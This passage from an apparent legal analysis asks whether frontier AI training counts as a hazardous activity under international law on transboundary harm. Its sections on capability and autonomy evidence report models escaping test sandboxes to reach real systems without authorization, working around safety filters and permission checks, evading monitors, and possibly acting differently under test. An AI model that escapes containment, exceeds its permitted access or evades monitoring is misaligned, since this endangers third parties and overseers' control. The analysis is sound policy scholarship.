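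The broad reading requires only that the final harm be physical. On this reading, patient deaths or broken turbines would meet the test, and a malfunctioning model would not count as a "policy decision". Two passages of the final text give this reading some support. In paragraph 2 of the general commentary, the International Law Commission referred to a growing ability to trace a chain of causation, including its "several intermediate links". In paragraph 9 of the commentary to Article 2, the Commission acknowledged that it "cannot forecast all the possible future forms" of transboundary harm.

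The stockpile example is the best argument against the broad reading, because a shell fired in war causes physical harm and the ILC still put it outside the test. The broad reading also reverses the order in paragraph 16, where physical consequences come first and harm results from them. The reference to "intermediate links" gives it little support, since the same sentence describes the whole chain as a "physical link" between cause and effect. The words about a policy decision are no longer in the commentary, and even in the drafts the absence of such a decision was not enough by itself.

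A middle reading fits the text better. Harm meets the test if machines or other physical processes bring it about without depending on a person who learns something from the model, is persuaded by it or decides to cause the harm. A command that opens a circuit breaker then counts as a physical cause, but a recipe for a poison does not, because it has no effect until someone follows it. The ILC did not formulate the test this way, but it can be inferred from the commentary, and it explains both halves of the stockpile example without covering textbooks. The phrase "physical quality" weakens this reading. A court that took the phrase to require some substance or destructive energy to cross the border would adopt the narrow reading instead.

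### Contagion and the limits of the definition

Infectious disease is a borderline case for the definition. Since the COVID-19 pandemic, some international lawyers have argued that the spread of a disease from one country to another is transboundary harm, which the country where it starts must take care to prevent. A virus physically damages the body, but its spread from one country to another depends on people's choices, such as a passenger's decision to board a plane and a relative's decision to meet the passenger at the airport.

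Those choices do not seem to break the chain. The passenger may not know about the infection, and the illness does not depend on what anyone believes or intends. If that is right, human conduct between an activity and the harm does not automatically exclude the harm. The soldier who fires a shell breaks the chain by deciding to use its destructive power, and the passenger makes no comparable decision.

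The word "activity" is a bigger problem for the contagion argument. The Articles apply to what someone plans or carries out, and an outbreak is an event. Growing a virus in a laboratory clearly qualifies. A government's failure to close its airports is harder to describe as a hazardous activity, and treating all international travel as one would remove most of the limits on the Articles' scope. A laboratory leak is also closer to what the drafters had in mind. The general commentary of 1996 listed "the ability to manipulate organisms and micro-organisms" among the developments behind new production methods with sometimes unpredictable consequences.

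A model that copied itself from one computer to another would spread much like a contagious disease, helped by owners who had not updated their software. AI fits "activity" better than an outbreak does, because a company plans and runs the training. It fits "physical quality" less well, because a virus is a particle that destroys cells, while a copied program is a pattern that damages nothing until a machine runs it. The contagion argument therefore supports counting harm that follows from a long chain of events involving unsuspecting people, but it does not settle whether software can be the physical cause that starts the chain.

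### Five routes from AI to harm abroad

The table lists five ways that developing or using a model could harm people in another country. The verdicts apply the middle reading and concern only the kind of causation, not how likely each harm is.

| Route | Links from the activity to the harm | Where a human choice or information enters |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre's emissions and water use | Generators burn fuel, or cooling systems draw water; the air or a shared river carries the effect abroad; people fall ill or run short of water | Nowhere, once the operator has started the equipment |
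| A model that disables a power grid or hospital by itself | The model sends commands; controllers abroad carry them out; power or equipment fails; people die | Staff choose earlier to give the model tools and access; nobody chooses the attack |
| A person who uses a model to make a pathogen | The model answers questions; the person makes and releases the pathogen; infection spreads | The answers are information; the person chooses to make and release the pathogen |
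| A cyberattack that destroys only data or money | A model or its user enters a foreign system and erases, copies or changes records; the owners suffer a loss | A user may order the attack; the damage is mainly to information |
| Mass persuasion or market disruption | The model produces messages or trades; people and trading programs react; opinions or prices change | At almost every link |

### Emissions and water use

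Environmental harm from the data centres used for training meets this requirement under any reading. A data centre with its own gas turbines emits nitrogen oxides, as a power station does, and many cooling systems evaporate large amounts of water. If the site is near a border or draws on a shared river, its effects abroad are of the same kind as the Trail smelter's, though whether they are significant depends on the site.

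The route covers little that is specific to AI, however. A data centre that streams films has the same physical effects as one that trains a frontier model with the same power and water. The government would have to examine the site's emissions and water use, but could approve it without asking what the model will be able to do.

Even if emissions bring a data centre within the Articles, the better view is that the risk assessment under Article 7 need not cover the model unless the model also poses a risk through physical consequences. A neighbouring state could argue that the assessment must always cover the model. On that reading, a model's effect on foreign elections would have to be assessed only if its data centre polluted, so the application of Article 1's limit to physical consequences would depend on how the data centre was powered.

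Greenhouse gases are a special case because those from any one source mix with emissions from the rest of the world. Pemmaraju wrote in 2023 that risks which nobody can attribute to a particular source or causal link, as with climate change, "require treatment on a different basis". In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm extends to greenhouse gas emissions. That weakens Pemmaraju's reason for treating them separately, although the Court was not interpreting Article 1.

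### A model that disables a power grid or hospital by itself

Suppose a model in training has a task that requires more computing power. It gets into an electricity company's network abroad and sends commands that trip the circuit breakers. A hospital's backup generator fails, and patients on ventilators die. Each step after the model's output is a physical response by a machine or a human body, so this scenario meets the requirement. It is the best argument for applying the Articles to frontier AI.

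The harm also comes from the nature of the activity. Developers train frontier models to find flaws in software and to carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, and those abilities make the attack possible. They correspond to the explosive properties in the stockpile example. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and although they disabled no machinery, the break-in showed that the early steps of such an attack can occur during testing. This conclusion applies to reinforcement learning, testing and use, the stages in which a model can act. It covers pretraining only if pretraining forms a single activity with those stages.

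Poor security at the electricity company would not take the case outside the Articles, just as damage from an explosion would still be covered if the house across the border was badly built. The developer's earlier decision to give the model network access does not break the chain of causation either, since every hazardous activity begins with a decision to carry it out.

The user's instructions make a greater difference. If a user orders the model to black out a city, the user has decided to attack, and the case belongs with weapons fired in war. Many real cases would fall between an attack and an accident. A user might ask a model to cut a company's costs, and the model might shut down a competitor's plant to do it. This is closer to an accident, because the user chose the goal but not the harmful means.

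Some hospital cases are also uncertain. If the model changes the settings of an infusion pump and the pump delivers a fatal dose, the model causes the harm through a machine. If it alters a patient's chart and a nurse gives the wrong dose, the harm depends on what the nurse believed. The nurse is as innocent as the infected passenger, but the passenger spreads the virus regardless of what he believes. The altered chart probably falls outside the middle reading, although a government already assessing the risk that the model could tamper with pumps would have little reason to ignore charts.

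### A person who uses a model to make a pathogen

A deliberate attack with a pathogen could kill far more people than a blackout, but it fits the Articles less well. The model supplies information, and a person must then obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the pathogen. The infection is physical and may spread across many borders, but it starts with a decision to use a weapon. By the reasoning of the stockpile example, this risk does not bring training or hosting the model within the Articles.

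The best argument against that verdict comes from the Alabama case, which the International Law Commission (ILC) discussed in paragraph 9 of the commentary to Article 3. During the American Civil War, Britain failed to stop the Confederacy from obtaining warships in British ports, and an arbitration tribunal found in 1872 that Britain had not shown due diligence. The ships did their damage because their crews chose to attack. The argument is that if the ILC could take its standard of care from such a case, another person's hostile intention cannot exempt an activity from that standard. But the ILC used the case to explain how careful a government must be, not which activities the Articles cover. Its stockpile example does address coverage, and it supports the verdict.

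The Articles can still cover part of this route when the harm is accidental. Growing dangerous viruses in a laboratory is a hazardous activity whether or not the staff consult a model, and the country where the laboratory is located has the duties under the Articles. If the staff follow a model's faulty advice and a virus escapes, the Articles still cover the laboratory's work, but the model's developer is linked to the escape through advice that the staff chose to follow.

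Automation could change the conclusion for the developer. If a model controlling laboratory robots made a dangerous organism that nobody asked for, and the organism escaped, no person would have had to read the model's output and act on it. The causal chain would be like the one in the power grid example, and running the model in that laboratory would meet the requirement.

### A cyberattack that destroys only data or money

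A person's decision to order a cyberattack breaks the causal chain between training and harm, as a decision to use a weapon does between manufacture and harm. If a model attacks without such an order, the question is instead whether the attack has physical consequences. The Articles cover harm to property but do not specify whether data are property.

Whether a cyberattack meets this requirement depends on what it does. Malicious software that leaves computers permanently unusable damages property in the ordinary sense. Erasing records is a less clear case. It changes the physical state of a storage device, but so does saving a file, and the owner may restore everything from a backup. The argument for coverage is stronger if a factory has to stop because its machines need the erased data, since paragraph 4 of the commentary to Article 2 lists industry among the things that harm can affect.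 Copying secret files leaves the originals unchanged. Moving money between accounts alters a record of who owns what, and the loss follows from the legal and social meaning of that record.

The ILC's later work on compensation also suggests that it had tangible losses in mind. Its 2004 draft principles, reprinted in a Convention on Biological Diversity background document, used the same physical test to define a hazardous activity. Their list of damage covered death and injury, loss of or damage to property, damage to the environment, and the costs of response and repair, but did not mention data or purely financial loss. The list is only moderate evidence, because it begins with "includes" and so may not be exhaustive, and because the text was still a draft.

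The Articles probably cover attacks that damage equipment and may cover attacks that stop industrial production, but they do not cover theft of data or money alone, because the harm must have a physical cause. In paragraph 7 of the commentary to Article 2, the International Law Commission accepted that a loss may become "significant" as people come to value a resource more, and data are certainly worth more to most businesses now than in 2001. Someone could use that passage to argue for including data, but it concerns how much harm is enough, and a very large financial loss can still lack a physical cause.

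In 2023, Pemmaraju wrote that parts of the standard of care in the Articles "may be considered applicable" to cyberattacks. He cited the scholar Akiko Takano, who compares cybersecurity with environmental protection and points out that both can involve physical and non-physical harm, including financial loss. Pemmaraju concluded that due diligence, prior authorization and cooperation "could progressively be extended" to such areas. However, he added that, given the scope of the Articles, risks unrelated to physical consequences need a different basis.

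Pemmaraju wrote that duties could be "extended" to cyberattacks, which implies that the Articles do not already cover all of them. His limit is harder to apply, because it also refers to harm that nobody can attribute to a source, and investigators can trace many cyberattacks. He therefore did not place every cyberattack outside the Articles, and an attack that wrecks a turbine fits his account of "foreseeable physical consequences". His views carry weight because of his role in the drafting, but he was writing in a personal capacity, not for the ILC.

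### Mass persuasion and market disruption

A model could write millions of messages that turn voters in another country against each other. The messages work only if people read them, believe them and act on them, so any harm comes almost entirely through information and human choice. Such harm does not meet the physical consequences requirement, even if a crowd burns down a government building, because the fire results from the crowd's decision rather than any physical quality of the model.

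Market disruption needs a different explanation because it may involve no human choice. Trading programs can respond to one another in fractions of a second, and a faulty model could set off a collapse in share prices before anyone noticed. The fall in prices, however, is not a physical consequence. The resulting bankruptcies and job losses resemble the economic harm that led the ILC to adopt the test, although they would come from a company's trading model rather than a state's monetary policy.

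A market model could still cause physical harm, for example if it traded electricity and its orders automatically switched power stations off. The resulting blackout would be a physical consequence of running the model, so the Articles could apply to it, but not to an earlier fall in the electricity company's share price.

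## Deciding in advance whether a training run carries enough risk

A model that trips circuit breakers in a foreign power grid would cause harm through physical consequences, but the Prevention Articles apply to the training run only if the risk is large enough. The government has to judge that risk before the run begins, when there is no finished model to test.

### How probability and magnitude combine

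Article 2(a) covers risks ranging from a high probability of significant harm to a low probability of disastrous harm. The International Law Commission defined "risk of causing significant transboundary harm" as a single phrase, instead of defining "risk" and "harm" separately, because the less likely the harm is, the graver it must be. The Commission drew on a 1990 code of conduct on accidental pollution of shared rivers and lakes, which defined risk as the combined effect of an undesirable event's probability and its magnitude. Under paragraph 2 of the commentary to Article 2, that combined effect must reach a level that counts as significant.

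Paragraph 3 excludes activities with a very low probability of causing harm that is merely significant. The ILC did not want the duties to apply to "virtually any activity", and almost anything people do near a border has a tiny chance of injuring someone on the other side.

Whether harm is significant depends more on the facts of the case than on law (paragraph 4). The threshold is lower than in some earlier disputes. The Trail Smelter tribunal referred to "serious consequence[s]", and the tribunal in the 1957 Lake Lanoux dispute between France and Spain used the word "seriously". If a model slowed a foreign website for a minute, the harm would be detectable but of a kind that states have to tolerate from one another. Closing a hospital's operating theatres for a day would be significant harm even if nobody died.

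### Four invented training runs

The table uses invented numbers to apply Article 2(a) to four training runs. Expected deaths are the probability of the harm multiplied by the number of deaths it would cause.

| Run | Probability of harm abroad | Harm if it happens | Expected deaths | Within Article 2(a)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | Moderate damage to a power network, no deaths | 0 | Yes |
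| B | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 deaths | 1,000 | Yes |
| C | 1 in 100,000 | 100 deaths | 0.001 | No |
| D | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 deaths | 1 | Unclear |

Runs A and B qualify because A has a high probability of significant harm and B has a low probability of disastrous harm. Run C does not qualify because its probability of harm is very low and the harm would be far smaller than run B's. Excluding run C suits the ILC's purpose, even though some people would call a hundred deaths a disaster, because at odds of 1 in 100,000 the combined effect of probability and harm is very small.

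The text leaves unclear whether the Articles cover run D, which is run B with the probability of disaster cut to 1 in a million. Paragraph 3 excludes activities with a very low probability of *significant* harm, but the ILC did not add such an exclusion for disasters. It also described an ultra-hazardous activity as one whose danger "is rarely expected to materialize", which could describe run D. But Article 2(a) refers to a "low" probability of disaster, and 1 in a million may be too low to fit that word. The Articles set no number for "low" or "very low".

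The Articles do not adopt expected value as the legal test either. They cover run A although its expected deaths are zero. They would also plainly cover a run with a 50% chance of killing two people abroad, because that is a high probability of significant harm. That run has one expected death, the same as run D, so if expected deaths were the test, the Articles would have to cover run D too, but nothing in the text requires that. A government can still use expected value to compare runs, as long as it does not treat the result as the legal answer.

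Nuclear power gives a rough idea of what states regard as a low probability. In *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999), the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group set a target for existing plants of fewer than one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of operation. It expected good accident management to make large releases of radioactivity at least ten times rarer. A plant that just met both figures and ran for 60 years would have about a 1 in 1,700 chance of a large release. Run B's probability is of that order, and run D's is several hundred times lower. The comparison is loose because treaties cover nuclear plants as a type, without requiring states to calculate a probability first.

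How run D is treated may also depend on what counts as one activity. If a developer carried out 500 such runs, their combined probability would be about 1 in 2,000, close to that of the nuclear plant. A government that assessed each run separately could approve all 500 without considering their combined risk.

### What a properly informed observer would know

Paragraph 14 of the commentary to Article 1 defines risk objectively, as the "appreciation of possible harm" that a properly informed observer had or ought to have had. A developer that underestimates a danger, or never thinks of it, can therefore still be carrying out a hazardous activity. A disaster does not prove that there was a risk if no such observer could have known of the danger at the time.

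The date of a run therefore matters. Someone assessing a run in 2023 had little evidence that a model might attack outside computers before its release. By the end of August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had all disclosed cases of models acting against real people or systems during testing. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) described risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". A government would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a similar incident in a later run.

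The ILC did not specify what information a properly informed observer has. Outsiders know only what companies publish, while a developer's staff can see unreleased test results and records of what a model did during training. The better reading is that the observer has whatever information the government could reasonably obtain, including from the company. Otherwise a government could keep an activity outside the Articles by not asking about it. The standard still does not assume perfect knowledge, and nobody can yet determine a model's future behaviour from its weights.

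This reading fits the state's continuing duty to look for risky activities. Under paragraph 10 of the commentary to Article 3, a state must make reasonable efforts to inform itself of the relevant facts. For AI, a government would at least need to find out which developers on its territory plan large training runs, and ask again as their methods change. This duty applies before anyone has established that a particular run is hazardous.

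### When the risk appears partway through training

The ILC's example of a reservoir weakened by an earthquake is a useful model for a training run whose risk appears midway. Under paragraph 15 of the commentary to Article 1, continuing to operate the reservoir is then an activity involving risk, although filling it was not. An earlier draft, published by the United Nations, also extended prevention to risks that arise or become known later.

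Suppose a government concludes that a planned run falls below the threshold. Two months later, staff test an unfinished version and find that it can break out of its isolated environment. From then on, continuing the run is a hazardous activity. The government can no longer rely on its earlier conclusion and has to require authorization for the rest of the run. OpenAI faced something like this in August 2026, when early evidence about Astra's abilities contributed to its pause.

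Unlike an earthquake, a new ability in a model may go unnoticed unless someone tests for it, so the ILC's other example, a hidden weakness that science reveals later, may be closer to AI. If researchers found that a common training method taught models to hide harmful actions, every run using that method could come within the Articles at once, including runs whose developers had noticed nothing unusual.

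Stopping a training run is easier than draining a reservoir, because developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and can resume from one later. The delay costs money and leaves chips idle, but it endangers nobody, so a government has little practical reason to let a run continue while it investigates whether the run is too risky.

### Sorting runs by training compute

Training compute is the easiest measure to apply beforehand, because a developer must plan the number of chips and the length of the run. Some laws already use thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations. A government can check a developer's figure against the data centre's chips and electricity use without understanding the model.

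A compute threshold can miss a dangerous run. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 operations for pretraining, and another company then uses 10^24 to teach the published model to attack computer networks. A threshold applied to each run separately would catch the pretraining but miss the second run, which uses 1% as much compute and creates most of the danger. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives it some of the larger model's abilities with much less compute.

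A model's abilities also depend on how much compute it uses when it runs. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that the shift towards this kind of compute weakens rules based on training compute, since the same weights can do more with longer reasoning. Two models with the same training compute can also differ in risk because of their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two have identical weights, but Mythos 5.1 has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted users.

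A compute threshold would also cover a very large model that only forecasts the weather or generates video. Compute is therefore more useful for deciding which developers must answer a government's questions than for deciding whether a run is hazardous.

### Predicting what the model will be able to do

A forecast of the model's abilities is closer to the legal question. Developers can predict some results of training with *scaling laws*, which are formulas fitted to smaller runs. A common form is L = E + A/C^α, where L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, C is the training compute, and E, A and α are the fitted constants. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute reduces the second term by about 11%.

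A model's error in predicting the next token does not show when the model will be able to break into a power company's network. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on how performance at particular tasks changes with scale, and found that it closely followed a simple predictable trend in only 39% of cases.

On long tasks, a smooth improvement in reliability at each step can produce a sudden change in overall success. If an attack needs 50 consecutive steps and a model succeeds at each with probability 0.95, it completes the attack about 8% of the time (0.95^50). If the probability for each step rises to 0.99, it succeeds about 60% of the time. A small error in forecasting the success rate for each step would therefore produce a large error in forecasting the success rate for the attack. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published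 in August, lists the possibility that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its assessment.

Forecasts can also flag harmless runs as risky. A developer may expect a model to become good at hacking and be wrong, or may be right but keep the model on computers with no outside connection. Predicted ability is evidence of how much harm a model could do, but the probability of harm also depends on what people let it access.

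### Testing at checkpoints

Testing a model during training lets a government observe some of what it would otherwise have to predict. According to the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic generally evaluates several versions during training and bases its final judgement on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. A government could require such tests before a developer moves from pretraining to reinforcement learning, or before it gives the model new tools. It cannot use them to decide whether the run should start, because they require a model that is already partly trained.

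The tests can also miss a dangerous model or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. In one test, a model has to design pieces of DNA that assemble into dangerous viruses and get past the screening that DNA manufacturers use. Anthropic acknowledged that the automatic scoring may reject some designs that would work and pass others that would not produce a functioning virus.

Tests with people avoid some of these errors but take longer. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 and novel biological weapons and pointed out that it relied on evaluations that take a lot of human work. Developers cannot realistically assemble a panel of virologists for every checkpoint. A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test, and Anthropic's August report lists the possibility that this is more common than the company believes. A reassuring result at a checkpoint lowers the estimated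 risk but does not rule out the danger.

### Looking at the planned tools and access

The ILC tied risk mainly to how and where an activity is carried out, so the measure of risk closest to its commentary is the tools and access planned for the model. A model that can run code on the open internet could reach a foreign hospital's computers, but the same model on isolated computers could do so only if something went wrong.

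After OpenAI disclosed its July incident, Anthropic checked the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a third party's test environment, or while interacting with one, and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker, and that in a small number of runs the agents used it against real targets. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls before resuming most of its work.

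But the plan may be wrong. OpenAI had put its models in an isolated environment, and according to Anthropic, they escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. A government relying on the plan would have judged that test harmless. Safeguards can also be missing by accident. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, described an 11-month period when Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors.

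A screen based only on access would also catch many harmless runs, because developers often give weak models web browsers. A sensible screen would cover both access and capability, including what would happen if the planned isolation failed. A capable model that is poorly isolated from the internet deserves more attention than a weak model with unrestricted access to it.

### Evidence about biological weapons

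Much of the published testing concerns biological and chemical weapons, but a deliberate attack with such a weapon probably fails the physical-consequences test. The test results would matter more if a court adopted the broad reading of that test, or if models began to run laboratories without human direction.

Anthropic's safety rules set two capability thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. These thresholds are company rules and do not measure how often anyone will attempt an attack.

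The detailed results for Mythos 5.1, which Opus 5.5 broadly resembled in these tests, are mixed. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. But the biology experts who worked with it rated its help at a median of only 2 out of 4, which means that it saved an expert meaningful time. They and other reviewers found that some of its quantities were guesses and that it made errors of orders of magnitude.

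For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic ran two exercises in which teams worked for 16 hours with the model's help on a problem involving either bacteria-infecting viruses or rare-earth metals. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). 13 of 16 participants in one exercise and 14 of 16 in the other thought the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that this method would detect a sudden advance beforehand. The results suggest that the models are becoming more useful to skilled people but still have weak judgement.

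The best evidence against a large effect on unskilled people is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026). In it, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus, one group with AI models and the internet and the other with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and the researchers' pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

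The trial shows that a high score on a written test does not necessarily lead to success in the laboratory. But so few people finished in either group that the trial cannot rule out a moderate benefit. It also tested novices, using models that are now more than a year old. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked trained scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development.

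### Evidence about models acting on their own

Evidence about models that act against their developers' wishes bears more directly on the Articles, because it concerns harm that no person has chosen. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that such behaviour causes catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It explained in the Mythos 5.1 card that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had increased its uncertainty. It kept the rating at "low" for Opus 5.5, and Mowshowitz tentatively accepted the same rating for Mythos 5.2.

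A "low" risk of catastrophic harm closely resembles Article 2(a)'s low probability of disastrous harm. The similarity suggests, but does not establish, that the activity falls within the Articles, because Anthropic was not interpreting them, did not quantify "low", and may have used the word for a probability as small as run D's. Even the earlier rating of "very low" would not have taken the activity outside the Articles, since the ILC excluded a very low probability only where the harm is significant but not disastrous.

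The behaviour Anthropic observed was mostly minor. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, apparently to finish a user's task and not to pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic found no long-term deception. At that rate, a model could still do this up to 10,000 times in a hundred million outputs. These findings suggest frequent small departures from instructions and give little information about the risk of a rare disaster.

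AISI's December report is about whether anyone would notice a more serious departure. It describes tests of monitors, usually other AI models that review an agent's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that developers cannot yet guarantee that models will behave as intended.

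*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any reasoning. The previous maximum was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning has nothing to read in such cases. It also reported that AISI told models to escape from simulated isolated environments while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 actually carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

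AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off and told it to escape. The 45% escape figure excludes refusals, which made up 64% of all the model's test runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest environment, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. Monitors caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The test shows what a model can do when asked, but does not measure how often one would try to escape by itself. The result suggests a higher risk mainly because it casts doubt on a safeguard developers rely on.

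### Disagreement about catastrophe

No disaster has occurred, so there is no past rate to calculate from. If an event has not happened in *n* comparable trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/*n*. Even 300 frontier runs without a disaster would show only that the probability was below about 1% per run. Showing that it was below run B's 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such runs, and the record would still be a poor guide to the risk from a new model with capabilities its predecessors lacked.

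Estimates therefore rest on argument, and they differ widely. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to keep control of it, and regard catastrophe from misaligned AI as speculative. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. But the question was about advanced AI in general, so a respondent could answer 10% and still think that the next training run was almost certainly safe.

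Experts with access to the same company's evidence also disagree. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. With access to some unpublished material, it concluded that the company had not adequately supported the claim, which is different from finding that the risk was high. Mowshowitz reports that by November METR estimated that AI was making Anthropic's own AI research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling due to AI. Mowshowitz thinks Mythos 5.2 should have triggered it, but Anthropic decided that it did not. This dispute is about how quickly models may improve, so it bears more on the reliability of capability forecasts than on the danger of the present model.

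The commentary does not explain what to do when properly informed observers disagree. Requiring consensus would make the objective standard nearly useless for new technologies, but if any expert's fear were enough, the standard would cover almost every run. A reasonable middle course is to ask whether well-informed people, including those with reasons to play the danger down, take the risk of a disaster seriously enough to act on it. They do for the most capable models trained with tools. Anthropic does not rate the risk as negligible, OpenAI has paused runs, and several developers' tests have produced the early steps of an unintended attack.

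On balance, a late-2026 reinforcement learning run for a frontier model, with tools and a plausible route to outside systems, therefore seems to carry the low probability of disastrous harm that Article 2(a) covers. This judgement rests on incomplete evidence, and someone who put the probability near run D's could reasonably reject it. It does not extend to small models or most specialized ones, and the case for it is much weaker when outsiders have tested the run's isolation. If a government cannot tell which kind of run a developer is planning, it must find out, because it has a continuing duty to identify hazardous activities.

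## How gene technology, geoengineering and pathogen research came to be treated as hazardous

Experts worried about genetically modified organisms, attempts to alter the climate and experiments on dangerous viruses before anyone could measure the risks, and governments had to classify these technologies on little evidence. Their responses show what kind of rule states have used to treat a technology as hazardous and how much general international law contributed, though they do not settle what the Prevention Articles mean.

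### Gene technology before there was any accident

The scientists who developed gene technology were the first to treat it as dangerous. In 1974 a group led by the American biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Nobody had fallen ill, but the group feared, for example, that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. After a conference at Asilomar in California, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 that required stricter containment for experiments suspected of being more dangerous. It relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

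International law followed in 1992 with the Convention on Biological Diversity. Article 3 repeats the no-harm rule, a state's general duty to keep activities on its territory from causing significant harm in other states. The parties did not think this rule was enough for gene technology, so they also agreed to control the risks of modified organisms at home (Article 8(g)) and to consider a separate protocol on moving them between countries (Article 19(3)).

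The text of the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety appears in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Adoption of the Cartagena Protocol and interim arrangements* (2000). Its preamble refers to growing public concern about "potential adverse effects" and to many countries' limited ability to cope with "known and potential risks", but mentions no accident. The Protocol rests on the precautionary approach. The Prevention Articles played no part in it, since the ILC adopted them a year later.

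### Advance informed agreement, step by step

The Protocol's main procedure applies before the first shipment of a living modified organism that someone intends to release into the importing country's environment, such as seed for planting. It has four steps:

1. The exporting country notifies the importing country's authority in writing, or makes the exporter do so. Its law must require the exporter's information to be accurate.
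2. Within 90 days, the importing country acknowledges the notification and chooses between its own rules and the Protocol's procedure. It also states whether the shipment must wait for its written consent or may go ahead after at least another 90 days without it.
3. If its consent is necessary, it decides within 270 days of receiving the notification. It can approve the import, attach conditions, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. Time spent waiting for information does not count.
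4. It gives reasons for any decision other than unconditional consent, and may change the decision later if new scientific information appears.

If the importing country misses either deadline, its silence does not count as consent. Article 10(6) expressly allows it to refuse an import even when the extent of possible harm is scientifically uncertain, but that decision controls only what enters its own territory. Like the treaties on pesticides and waste, the Protocol gives the receiving country a veto that the Prevention Articles do not provide.

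A different procedure covers crops meant for food, feed or processing. A country that approves such a crop for domestic use must inform all the parties within 15 days through a shared database, the Biosafety Clearing-House, if the crop may be exported. Notifying all the parties at once would suit the publication of model weights better than a letter to one importing country, but because the notice follows the decision, it would come too late to prevent anything.

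### Contained work and the limits of "living organism"

The rules for laboratory work are lighter. Advance informed agreement does not apply to organisms destined for contained use, meaning work in a facility whose measures "effectively limit" their contact with the outside environment. Parties must still ensure that people develop and handle modified organisms in a way that prevents or reduces the risks. Article 16 requires measures against accidental spread across borders, such as a mandatory risk assessment before an organism's first release. Article 17 requires parties to notify countries that an accidental release may affect. These duties closely resemble the Prevention Articles' rules on assessment and emergency warning.

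A model running in an isolated test environment is comparable to an organism in contained use. On that comparison, states would probably not expect notice of well-contained AI training. But the exemption depends on effective containment. In 2026, OpenAI's models twice reached outside systems from environments that the company had believed were closed, and a biological laboratory with that record would have trouble calling its work contained.

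The Protocol's definitions are less helpful for extending it to software by analogy. A "living organism" must be a biological entity that can transfer or replicate genetic material. The full DNA sequence of a modified virus, sent abroad as a computer file, does not fit the definition, even though a laboratory could order the DNA and rebuild the virus. Model weights are more like the sequence file than the virus, except that a computer can run them without any laboratory work.

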